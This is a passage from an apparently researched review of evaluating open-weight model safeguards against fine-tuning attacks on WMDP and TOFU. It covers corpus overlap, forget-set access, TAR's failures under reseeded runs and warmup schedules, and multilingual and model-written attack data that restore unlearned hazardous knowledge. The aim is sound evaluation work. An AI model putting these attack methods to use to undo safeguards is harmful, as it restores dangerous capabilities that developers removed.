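Five cases are far too few for such a narrow estimate. Even if they had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of genuine matches would run from 0.5% to 72%, so the corpus could teach anything from almost none of the test to a third of it. But the five were the first matches in the list. Judging by the numbering, five of the first six questions had a match, compared with 46% overall, so the start of the list may not be typical.

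The keyword search can also overcount or undercount. It accepted "specially" as a match for "special", which inflates the count. It can't match an answer made up of short words or abbreviations, and it misses passages that express the answer in other words. Because of these missed matches, 46.1% is not strictly an upper bound, though Hu, Rostami and colleagues call it one. They also show only one passage for each question, so other passages in the corpus may contain answers to some of the four rejected questions.

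They point out that a low overlap would explain SHRED's small effect on the cybersecurity score. But poor unlearning would explain it too, so the small effect is weak support for the estimate. The five cases do show that keyword matches are a poor measure of what a model learns from a corpus, and that 46.1% is probably much too high.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues did not inspect any biology matches, so the 92.9% could be similarly inflated. If only a fifth of those matches were genuine, the corpus would contain answers to about 19% of the biology test. Coincidental matches also have more chances to occur in the biology corpus, which has around 150 million tokens, compared with about 8 million in the cybersecurity corpus they used. The biology corpus includes papers the questions were based on, which is a stronger reason to expect high overlap but does not establish how many questions the corpus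 answers.

They present the study as a test of an assumption behind WMDP, that models learned the tested knowledge from the forget corpus. Li and colleagues describe the corpora as approximating the hazardous subject and do not claim that models learned the tested knowledge from them. They wanted unlearning methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge from limited samples.

RMU seems to lower scores even on questions that its training corpus doesn't answer. Dang and colleagues report that it lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.5% to 28.8%, removing 79% of the part above chance, though the cybersecurity corpus probably answers few of the questions. In biology, it removed about 90%.

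### How overlap biases the result

Suppose a model knows nothing about the blocked subject and an attack then teaches it everything in the corpus. If the corpus answers a share $c$ of the questions and guessing scores $g$, the model's expected score is

$$g + (1 - g)\,c$$

This assumes that the model guesses on every question the corpus does not answer. For WMDP, $g$ is 25%. If the corpus answers 92.9% of the questions, the model will score about 95%. If it answers 15%, the model will score only about 36%, even though it has learned every fact in the text.

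When the attack data and the test questions overlap heavily, the attack can teach the model the material on the test. The score rises because experts drew the questions from the same papers the model was just trained on, and an evaluator may underrate the safeguard by concluding that it failed to remove the knowledge. The score can also exaggerate how much the attacker has gained, since the model may know much less about parts of the field that the corpus does not cover. Running the same attack on a control model that was never exposed to the knowledge can reveal the problem.

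When the attack data and the test questions overlap little, an attack can look weak even if it taught the model a great deal of hazardous knowledge. An evaluator who sees a score of 36% may overstate the safeguard by reporting that the model resisted fine-tuning, when the test covered other topics. A never-exposed control does not help, because it will also score low after learning the same material.

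Low overlap between the attack data and the test questions matters most for safeguards that keep knowledge out of a model, such as pretraining filtering, because the test can only detect newly learned facts that its questions cover. It matters less for safeguards that only hide knowledge, because that knowledge can return even if the attack text contains none of the answers.

The formula also helps interpret Li and colleagues' fine-tuning test. If the forget corpus contains the answers to 15% of the cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning on it could have raised the score of a model that was only guessing to about 36%. Zephyr-7B scored about 43% before unlearning, so a full recovery to that level would have to include some knowledge that unlearning left in place. But if the corpus contains the answers to a third of the questions, which the five inspected cases do not rule out, fine-tuning on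 it could explain the whole recovery.

The overlap makes O'Brien and colleagues' main result on filtered models more convincing. The attack corpus included papers used to write the test questions, which should have helped the attack, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Shared sources may also partly explain a later result, in which training on WMDP papers raised scores more than training on an equal amount of text that the filter had removed. The removed text may have been just as hazardous but less closely matched to the questions.

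Averaging the two subjects' scores hides these differences. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports this average alongside the separate scores. An evaluator who reported only the average after an attack would be combining a biology test whose material the attack corpus may cover with a cybersecurity test whose material it mostly does not.

### Corpora written from the questions

Some researchers write the corpus from the test questions. Sondej and Yang did this for their unlearning method, CIR, because they found that the existing WMDP corpora contained mostly harmless text. *RepSelect* uses the same approach.

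Both studies started from Deeb and Roger's version of the benchmark, which leaves out near-duplicates and questions that test skills. They kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters and dropped those with answers such as "all of the above". This left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions, about 15% of the original number in each subject. GPT-4.1 then wrote 20 simple sentences for each question, all restating the fact that the question tests. Using more than three made unlearning worse, probably because the first sentences were the best, so the researchers used only three per question.

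In *RepSelect*, the defender unlearns all 567 biology sentences, the attacker fine-tunes on 282 of them, and the evaluator scores the model on the 95 questions that those 282 do not cover. Sondej and Yang also unlearn every fact, but they attack with 80% of the facts and score the model on the other 20%. In both studies, the defender's text contains every answer in the test, while the attacker's text is meant to contain none of the scored answers.

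*RepSelect* describes this split in two contradictory ways. In one appendix, unlearning covers all the questions, while in another, the attacker's half is separate from the unlearning corpus. If the attacker trains on facts the model never unlearned, the attack may do less to reverse the unlearning, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. The first description is probably correct, because 567 sentences is exactly three for each of the 189 questions.

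The split keeps the scored facts out of the attack text, and removing near-duplicates makes it less likely that one question reveals the answer to another. But both studies split the data by question, not by source paper, so two questions from the same paper can end up on opposite sides. This is less of a problem than it would be if the attack text were whole papers, because each sentence is meant to state only one fact. GPT-4.1 was told to write simple sentences without unnecessary text, which Sondej and Yang wanted so as to limit the damage from unlearning. This should also reduce leakage, though a sentence could still contain a term that helps with a related question.

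The main limitation is that the defender knows the test questions in advance. Li and colleagues deliberately did not assume that an unlearning method would have access to the WMDP questions, because they wanted methods that generalise from a sample of text to the whole subject. A good result with question-derived sentences shows that a method can durably remove a list of known facts, but it overstates how well the method would remove knowledge of hazardous biology in general. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts.

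The tests are also small. Sondej and Yang dropped questions that their model answered worse than chance and set some others aside for development, which left 112 biology questions for their main results. A fifth of that is about 22 questions, so each one is worth more than four percentage points.

### Keeping the sources apart

The most direct remedy is to remove the questions' source papers from the attack corpus. In biology, the attacker would probably lose only about 5% of the papers. But the evaluator needs a record of which paper each question came from, and the tested fact may remain in the corpus because reviews and later studies repeat important findings. The evaluator could also remove every paper that mentions the fact. But a real attacker would have those papers, so each further cut makes the attack less realistic and the safeguard look stronger.

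The evaluator can also write new questions from papers outside the attack corpus and compare the model's gain on them with its gain on the original questions. If the two sets are equally difficult and the model gains much more on the original questions, the attack probably taught it some of the test. To check whether a low WMDP score understates what the attack taught, the evaluator can write questions from the attack corpus. If the model answers these well but still fails WMDP, it has learned the text, and its WMDP score is low because the corpus doesn't match the test.

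New questions are expensive, though. Those in WMDP cost roughly $50 each, and new ones on hazardous subjects need the same expert checks. Li and colleagues have a private set of 122 biology questions, which they withheld because they contained sensitive information. Zephyr-7B and a larger model, Yi-34B, each scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning with a forerunner of RMU. The unlearning therefore reached beyond the published questions. But Li and colleagues do not say whether the forget corpus includes the sources of the private questions, so the two may still share sources. With only 122 questions, the margin of error on a score is also up to nine percentage points.

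Evaluators who use the held-out-facts test can instead split the material by source document. All the questions from one paper then go on the same side, and the attack text comes only from papers on the attacker's side. This prevents the attacker from training on a paper that also supplied scored questions. Papers on opposite sides can still report the same finding, so the evaluator may have to group related papers as well.

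If the groups become too broad, the attack data and the test may cover different subjects. Training on the attack data might then fail to bring back the hidden knowledge that the test covers, and the safeguard would look better than it is. Grouping also makes the result less precise, because a model's answers to questions from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. In cybersecurity, where many questions have no source document, an evaluator would have to group them another way, such as by software tool.

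An evaluator can also test whether shared subject matter affects the result by repeating the attack with unrelated text in the same format. Pan and Wang did this with prompts instead of fine-tuning. They took a Llama-3-8B model that had unlearned cybersecurity with NPO and put five questions, with feedback on the model's answers, before each test question. The model scored 27.1% without the added questions, 31.5% when they came from the cybersecurity test, and 31.1% when they were about sociology. The small recovery therefore had little to do with shared subject matter, though fine-tuning on the two kinds of text might give a different result.

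For any attack corpus, evaluators can report the share of test questions it answers alongside the score. They could estimate this share by drawing a random sample from all the questions, including those without a keyword match, and checking whether the corpus answers each one. A sample of 100 questions would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and 400 would give about five. The checkers would have to search the whole corpus for each question, not just the passage around a matching word, and they could still miss answers that a model can piece together from several documents.

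Evaluators could report the gain from fine-tuning separately for questions whose answers are in the attack corpus and for all other questions. A similar gain on both sets would suggest that fine-tuning restored hidden knowledge. A gain only on the first set would suggest that the attack taught the model those answers. The contrast is not conclusive, because facts in the corpus may also be more common in the rest of the literature. The original model may have known those facts better, in which case fine-tuning would also restore more hidden knowledge of them.

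## Should the test attacker get the defender's own corpus?

Evaluators should run at least one attack with the defender's own forget set, but not rely on it alone. Few real attackers have such well-chosen text, so the test can make a safeguard look weaker than it would be in practice. It can also make the safeguard look stronger than it is, because the defender built it around that text and may have left it open to attacks that use other text.

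### The case for handing over the forget set

Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An open-weight model has no key, and a developer who counts on attackers not having the right text is relying on a secret that the developer doesn't control. The WMDP biology corpus consists of published papers anyway. The weights also stay in circulation permanently, so the safeguard has to hold against whatever text people gather in later years.

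Giving the attacker the forget set also makes the test more cautious. If no other text would work better, a safeguard that withstands an attack with the forget set should also withstand attackers with worse text. An evaluator who gives the attacker worse text has to guess what real attackers could obtain, and underestimating that leads to false assurance.

Attackers can also share their results. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that people already fine-tune open-weight models for harmful uses and pass them on, and count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Only one person needs a good corpus, because everyone else can download the finished model. A test built around a typical attacker would miss this risk.

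### The case for what an outsider could gather

Some forget sets are unavailable to attackers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) used a private collection of text on hazardous chemistry for one of its defences. An attack with that text measures protection against someone who has stolen the defender's files or done equivalent work. If the safeguard fails this test, a developer may discard it even though it would have stopped nearly everyone else.

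*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also gives a precedent for certifying protection against a limited attacker, the rating of residential safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. A claim about a model could likewise specify the money, expertise and time that the attacker has for collecting text. Without such limits, "what an outsider could gather" means whatever the evaluator happened to gather, so a cursory search makes the safeguard look strong.

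Someone who already has the forget set also gains less from the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the WMDP biology corpus, then put the matching abstract in the prompt with each question. Their filtered models answered well without fine-tuning. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt. They note that someone who can search for such text could also read it without the model's help. A safeguard's failure against an attacker who holds all the text is therefore weak evidence about how much danger the model adds.

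The two camps are partly answering different questions. Attacking with the forget set tests whether the safeguard holds against an attacker with good text, and using an outsider's corpus shows how many people it would stop. A safeguard that fails against the forget set is still worth testing with an outsider's corpus, because it may stop people who have worse text.

### Could a different corpus do more damage?

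The forget set may not be the strongest text an attacker could have, though both cases treat it that way. It is only a sample of a subject, and it can be narrow. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues had a language model label passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages on cellular biology became the forget set and the other 42,426 became the retain set. They scored their models on WMDP, which has many questions about viruses, so some of the text most relevant to the test may have ended up in the retain set.

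A defence can also overfit to the text used to build it. Machine learning researchers normally keep test data out of training for this reason, and an attack that uses the defender's own corpus breaks that rule.

In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, an attack with benchmark questions got O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model past 60%. The different corpus may have done more damage, but giveaway questions and a higher learning rate may explain the result.

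### One corpus behind the filter, the attack and the test

The same concern applies to the pretraining filter. O'Brien and colleagues drew its keywords from the papers in the WMDP biology forget corpus, using the language model Llama 3.3 70B to list key terms. They then attacked the filtered models with the same papers, some of which WMDP's experts had used as the basis for test questions.

This test is severe in one respect, since an outsider with a similar amount of less relevant text would probably have done worse. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, which is good evidence that the filter kept out much of the knowledge in this corpus and that two passes through the papers did not fully replace it.

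Giving the attacker the defender's corpus leaves gaps in that corpus untested. If the corpus barely covers some branch of hazardous biology, the keyword list would probably lack that branch's terms, so documents about it could stay in the training data. The attack text would barely cover the branch either, and the test might contain few questions on it. A model could then know the branch well and still score low before and after the attack. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text instead wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evaluator would still be scoring the model on the same questions.

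In a later experiment, O'Brien and colleagues attacked with documents that the filter had removed, and scores rose less than with the WMDP papers. This counts against the worry that another corpus would do more damage. But the filter had picked out those documents with keywords from the WMDP corpus, so the experiment didn't test text that the keywords had missed.

A developer could check for such gaps by dividing the corpus by topic before building the filter, then taking keywords from some topics and the attack data and questions from others. This requires training a new model from scratch. It would take less compute to test O'Brien and colleagues' released models with papers and questions chosen by experts who had seen neither the keyword list nor the WMDP corpus. If the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on some topics, the filter had probably missed those topics.

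### Is good text harder to get than computing time?

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to limit attackers more than computing does. Each run of their main attack used about 34 processor-hours, which probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent. For data, they cite Li and colleagues' figure of more than $200,000 for making WMDP.

That figure overstates what an attacker would have to spend on a similar corpus. It also covers 3,668 questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology papers are already published, so the cost is the expertise needed to choose them. Even if the whole $200,000 had gone on the biology forget corpus, that would be about $8 per paper, far too little to pay an expert to read each one, so most of the experts' time probably went into the questions. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning corpus would cost less than the WMDP total, "potentially tens of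 thousands of dollars" plus significant help from experts.

A dangerous corpus would probably cost more to compile. WMDP covers proxy knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues expect it to be harder to find people with the expertise to compile truly hazardous material. In biology, Tamirisa and colleagues could use the WMDP corpus to attack with text that they had not used in the defence. They could not obtain an equally good second corpus for chemistry or cybersecurity, so they left those attacks out. This suggests that good text can be scarce even for specialists, though they don't say how hard they looked.

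For many safeguards, the attacker needs hardly any data. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, ten excerpts of general biology restored nearly as much of an unlearned model's score as text from the forget set did. Refusal training can be undone with similarly little data. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, and the models then scored 0.86 and 0.93 on StrongREJECT, where 1 is the most harmful. A lack of data can limit the attacker only if the safeguard has kept the knowledge out of the model.

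Even then, the work has to be done only once, because both the corpus and the modified model are easy to copy. It would also take less work if language models could write a usable substitute for the corpus, or if newer models learned more from each paper. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn from fewer examples will need more extensive filtering.

It is also unclear how the effort spent on a corpus affects the strength of the attack, and O'Brien and colleagues leave this to future work. They compared WMDP papers with filtered-out text, but this doesn't settle the question because the WMDP papers were also closer to the test questions. A cleaner experiment would attack the same filtered model with several corpora of equal size that took different amounts of work to build, and score it on questions that weren't drawn from any of them.

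Later research on filtering complicates the argument further. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give durable protection, but filtering out narrower scientific topics does not seem to. They also cite Wallace and colleagues, who found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reason is hard to establish because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. If a filter leaves most of a subject in the training data, an attacker doesn't need an expensive corpus.

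### TAR and its 26 attackers

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, shows how the defender's own data can affect a test. Tamirisa and colleagues start with a model that has already unlearned the hazardous subject. They then simulate fine-tuning attacks on it and adjust its weights so that the attacks fail. The training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

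where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $a$ is a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. For hazardous knowledge, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next token in forget-set text. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model before the attack still handles harmless text well. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these aims.

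Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps. The tests of the finished biology model consisted of 26 attacks of 500 steps each, with various optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and training texts. The texts varied much less than the number of attacks suggests.

| Attack text | Number of attacks | Did the defence train with this text? |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular-biology forget set | 20 | Yes, as attack text |
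| Retain set | 2 | Yes, as text to preserve |
| Forget set, then retain set | 2 | Yes, including attacks in the opposite order |
| WMDP biology forget corpus | 2 | No |

The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, while an RMU model's score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was also more robust than earlier methods when the attack text was new to it. That text came from the Pile and may not have been entirely independent, because the Pile also contains papers from PubMed, the source of the WMDP corpus.

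An average over 26 attacks can be low even if some of them succeed completely. If two attacks had restored the full 70.5% and the other 24 had left the model at about 32%, the average would still be 35.2%. TAR was in fact less reliable against LoRA, which accounted for two of the 26 attacks, and against some learning rates outside the range it had trained on.

After Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training that combined the retain and forget sets, the score that such attacks reached fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that the method can fix a known weakness, but the lower score is no longer independent evidence about attacks the defender hasn't thought of.

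### What changed the verdict

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and found it much easier to break than the original results had suggested. They first reran three of the original attacks with the same forget set and code, running each for 1,000 steps with five random seeds that changed the order of the training examples. Two of these attacks had originally failed completely, and the third had reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best seed for each attack passed 60%. An attacker could therefore defeat the safeguard by repeating an attack that had failed.

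Some runs failed because TAR made the first few weight updates extremely large, which seemed to damage the model before it could recover the knowledge. The attack worked much more reliably when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start and then declined. The forget set had been good enough as attack text, but the original evaluators had missed the training settings that made it work.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software fault that helps explain the difference. A program had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders that had also been used to train the defence. After they corrected this, the defence held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, but results varied at 1,000 steps. The revised paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps. According to Qi and colleagues, the original had claimed up to 5,000.

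Qi and colleagues also attacked with the retain set alone, which largely restored the score. They take this as a sign that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The way the defenders divided their text weakens this argument, because it could leave passages about viruses in the retain set. The attack processed 64,000 examples, so the model may have learned some answers from them. Still, the much smaller forget set, which covers cellular biology, also brought the score above 60%. That set probably doesn't contain the answers to that many WMDP questions, so the weights must have retained much of the knowledge.

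Problems with the defender's data also affected the results. In the first TAR model, the instruction-following part of the retain set contained a lot of text from the forbidden subject. That model scored about 25% in the standard test, but more than 45%, without any fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A second model, trained on cleaner data, did not have this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

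Qi and colleagues found similar problems in RepNoise, an earlier defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful requests. Its developers had never shuffled the attack data in their tests. When Qi and colleagues shuffled it, the most successful of five attack runs at two of the learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Training on a hundred harmless examples also restored much of the defended model's ability to answer harmful requests.

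### Where these defences stand in 2026

Defences of this kind still fail against thorough attacks, and TAR's partial successes have come with a large loss of general knowledge. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, TAR failed within 66 steps. Hossain and colleagues, who studied refusal of harmful requests instead, found that the published TAR model's worst StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

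They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to each of three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven withstood all the full-strength attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, remain vulnerable even to attackers who do no fine-tuning.

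These results don't carry over directly to pretraining filtering, which Hossain and colleagues did not test. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and easily went wrong, so their experiments don't show how TAR and filtering compare under the same attack. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think a practical defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

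## Do translated or reworded attack data change the result?

Rewording or translating the attack data can change how much a model recovers, because unlearning may suppress one wording, format or language more thoroughly than the facts themselves. NPO, for example, lowers the probability of the forget-set text, but the probability of a paraphrase or translation falls only to the extent that the model produces it in the same way as the original. RMU scrambles the activations that forget-set text causes, and the same fact in Turkish may cause different activations.

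Suppose a defender unlearns a set of English questions and answers, but the model can still state the facts in Spanish. An evaluator who fine-tunes and scores the model on English questions tests only the form that the defender suppressed, so the model may pass.

An evaluator who uses only translated or reworded attack data can also overestimate the safeguard. For example, fine-tuning on a Spanish corpus may not change the weights that suppress the English answers.

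### Paraphrases of the forget set

Chen and colleagues compared six mixtures of attack data on the TOFU benchmark. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned all 4,000 questions and then unlearned 400 of them. Each attack made one pass through its data at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of each forgotten answer a model could complete. The control is a model retrained without the 400 questions. FRP (Forget-Retain Pruning) is their own method.

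| Attack data | Control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain set | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Paraphrased forget set | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Forget and retain text in equal parts | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Full forget and retain sets | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |

The sixth mixture, which combined forget-set text with general text, raised the NPO model only to 0.099. Training on the full forget and retain sets together was the strongest attack on every unlearned model, and by far the strongest on RMU. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks are strong when they use the forgotten examples and recover far less when they use indirect substitutes.

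The table supports only part of that conclusion. The forget set alone contains the same 400 forgotten examples, yet attacking with it barely changed the RMU model's score. Paraphrases did nearly as well as the original wording, with scores lower by 0.001 for RMU, 0.009 for NPO and 0.015 for FRP. Rewording therefore explains very little of the gap between the paraphrases and the strongest attack.

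The amount of training probably explains more. One pass through 4,000 questions takes about ten times as many updates as one pass through 400. The strongest attack was also close to failing, since the same mixture raised the RMU model only to 0.047 at half the learning rate. At double the rate, the model reached 0.611. An attack with a tenth of the updates may therefore have stopped too soon. Training on the retain set took nearly as many updates but left the RMU model at 0.039, so the attack apparently needed both the forgotten examples and a long enough run.

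Chen and colleagues say that a setting is uninformative about robustness if every method's score rises by less than 0.10. Only the full mixture raises any method's score by at least that much. The paraphrase result is therefore weak evidence that rewording makes an attack less effective, and an evaluator who had run only that attack would have called all three models robust. A fairer comparison would replace the original questions in the full mixture with the paraphrases, or train on the paraphrases for ten passes.

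Scores from longer runs would also need to be compared with the control's. After ten passes through the full mixture, the RMU model scored 0.999, NPO 0.820 and FRP 0.752, but the control had reached 0.365 by learning the answers from the attack data.

The comparison covers one small model and facts that researchers had added to it by fine-tuning. The result may not hold for other RMU versions of that model. In Chen and colleagues' main results, a different version's score rose from 0.056 to 0.420 after one pass through the forget set alone.

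### Questions or full text

A defender can use either exam questions or scientific papers to specify the same subject for unlearning. Feng and colleagues tested whether the attack data has to have the same format as the unlearning data. They took one model that had unlearned WMDP biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from full text, and fine-tuned each separately on retain-set questions and on retain-set text. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the formats matched.

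However, the unlearning method changed along with the format. One model was unlearned with NPO on questions, and the other with RMU on full text. NPO models may recover more easily when attacked with questions, and RMU models when attacked with prose, whatever format the defender used. Testing both methods with both formats would separate the effect of the method from that of the format.

Practice with the test format is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The test was multiple-choice, so practice should have made questions the better attack data for both models, but full text tended to work better on the model that had unlearned from full text. The result also fits *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which found that sentence form can matter more than subject.

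Unlearning doesn't necessarily hold up when the attack data is in a different format from the unlearning data. In Rosati and colleagues' attacks, benchmark questions quickly reversed the unlearning in an RMU model that had presumably unlearned from papers. But if an evaluator tries only one format and the attack fails, the format may be the reason. Feng and colleagues conclude that a successful evaluation may require knowing how the defender did the unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know this can run the attack in both formats.

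### Asking in another language

Most of the multilingual evidence comes from studies that unlearn in one language and then ask questions in another, without further fine-tuning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, then trained it in the same or another language to say that it didn't know the facts about two of TOFU's fictional authors. A language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

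The table gives percentage scores for questions in the language in which the model learned the facts. The scores after unlearning are calculated from the average changes that Xiang and colleagues report for five random choices of authors.

| Learned in | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
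| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning in the original language removed nearly all the correct answers, while unlearning in another language usually left most of them. The main exceptions were German and Turkish facts, about half of which disappeared after unlearning in English. Unlearning in Turkish had less effect on English, lowering the score by only 16 points. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning carried over best between languages that share a script or a family, and from languages that were common in the model's original training data.

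Other studies find that unlearning carries over unevenly between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly affects the language it was done in, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds frequent transfer between closely related languages but much less across some languages and scripts. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 languages and counts each combination of question and answer language as a separate route to the knowledge. Unlearning blocked fewer than 20% of the alternative routes as fully as the one it targeted.

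Unlearning methods designed for several languages may do better. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual unlearning, tested languages that were left out of the unlearning. On one measure, LingTea, the only method designed for several languages, kept its improvement, while the other methods scored close to the original model.

These results matter for any model that has learned a hazardous subject from sources in several languages. Unlearning with an English forget set might suppress what the model learned from English papers but leave much of what it learned from Chinese ones. WMDP's questions are in English, so the model could score low and still answer users who ask in Chinese.

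A low score in a second language is harder to interpret. Before any unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in English scored 11% on German questions when it answered in German. When Xiang and colleagues told it to answer the same questions in English, it scored 72%. The model could therefore process the German questions and had stored many of the answers, but it often failed to produce them in German. Evaluators need a score in the same language from before unlearning, and should also let the model answer in the language in which it probably learned the facts.

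Unlearning in one language can also damage a model's abilities in others. In one setting of *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), after NPO was applied in Arabic, the model scored 0.596 on Arabic questions about knowledge it was meant to keep, but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. A model in that state would give few answers in those languages, forbidden or harmless.

Xiang and colleagues also found signs that unlearning suppresses answers in a similar way in every language. They calculated how unlearning a different group of authors changed the model's activations on English questions, then reversed that change in the unlearned model as it ran. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B, and also recovered some in the other languages. Because the calculation used other authors, it can't have supplied the missing facts. The percentages are an upper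 limit because the researchers chose the strength of the change using the test questions. The procedure also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, which an attacker may not have.

### Fine-tuning in another language

If the suppression is shared between languages, fine-tuning in one language might restore answers in another. Prompting alone can't test this, because it shows only what the model already answers in the second language. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), which tests an unlearning method called TRU on WMDP biology, treats translated prompts and relearning as separate attacks. The relearning attacks trained the model once on 15 samples or three times on five, and lowered its unlearning quality only from 7.01 to 6.56 and 6.62. A model could pass both kinds of test and still fail after fine-tuning on translated text, and 15 samples is a very small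 training set.

TamperBench includes a multilingual attack, but it covers only French and tests refusal instead of knowledge. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned every weight on a machine translation of their harmful requests and answers. The average harmfulness score across the 21 models was 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the untranslated version with the same range of training settings. Translation errors may account for some of the difference.

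Hossain and colleagues based this attack on work by Poppi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning in one language can undo a model's safety training in all its languages. That result is plausible for refusal, because a willingness to comply doesn't depend on particular words, but it may not apply to facts. After Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the TOFU facts in German, it scored 90% on German questions but 16% on English ones. For facts taught in Chinese, the English score was 8%.

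Translated attack data could therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is if the evaluator tests the model only in English. A filtered model might learn a lot from Russian papers but improve little on WMDP, even though a Russian speaker could use what it had learned. Multiple-choice questions might reduce this problem, since the model only has to recognise the answer, but the evaluator should also test it in the language of the attack data.

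The held-out-facts test could show whether fine-tuning in a second language restores hidden knowledge. The defender would unlearn all the facts in English. The evaluator would fine-tune the model on half of them in French, then ask about the other half in both languages. Comparing the French scores before and after fine-tuning would show whether French prompts alone were enough to get the answers. If the English score also rose, fine-tuning in French had undone some of the English suppression. Repeating the attack with the same facts in English, for the same number of updates, would show how much the language matters. Both attacks would also need a never-exposed control.

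O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on filtered models do not show whether translating the attack data changes the result. They pretrained the models on English web text and attacked them with the WMDP corpus. Those models would probably learn little from papers in a language that barely appeared in their training data, so a failed attack with such papers would be almost no evidence that a multilingual model would resist the same attack.

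A filter for multilingual training data would also need keywords in each language. A list drawn from English papers would miss many documents in other languages, except where they use the same technical terms. The model could then learn the subject from those documents, and an English test might not detect it. After Qwen learned the TOFU facts in Turkish, it scored 11% on English questions when it answered in English and 44% when Xiang and colleagues told it to answer in Turkish.

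## Can model-written text replace scarce literature?

A language model can expand a small set of documents into a much larger corpus, and another model can learn far more from that corpus than from the documents alone. Replacing the documents entirely is harder, because the model that writes the text must then supply the facts itself.

If a language model can do part of the experts' work of choosing and preparing text, scarce data and the need for expert curation give less protection than they seem to. A test that fine-tunes only on human-written papers may then overstate how well the safeguard works, since an attacker could use model-written text that teaches the same facts more effectively.

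An attacker could use a model to reword documents they already have, to turn those documents into questions and answers, or to write about the subject from its training alone. An attacker with no documents has only the last option.

### Stretching a small corpus

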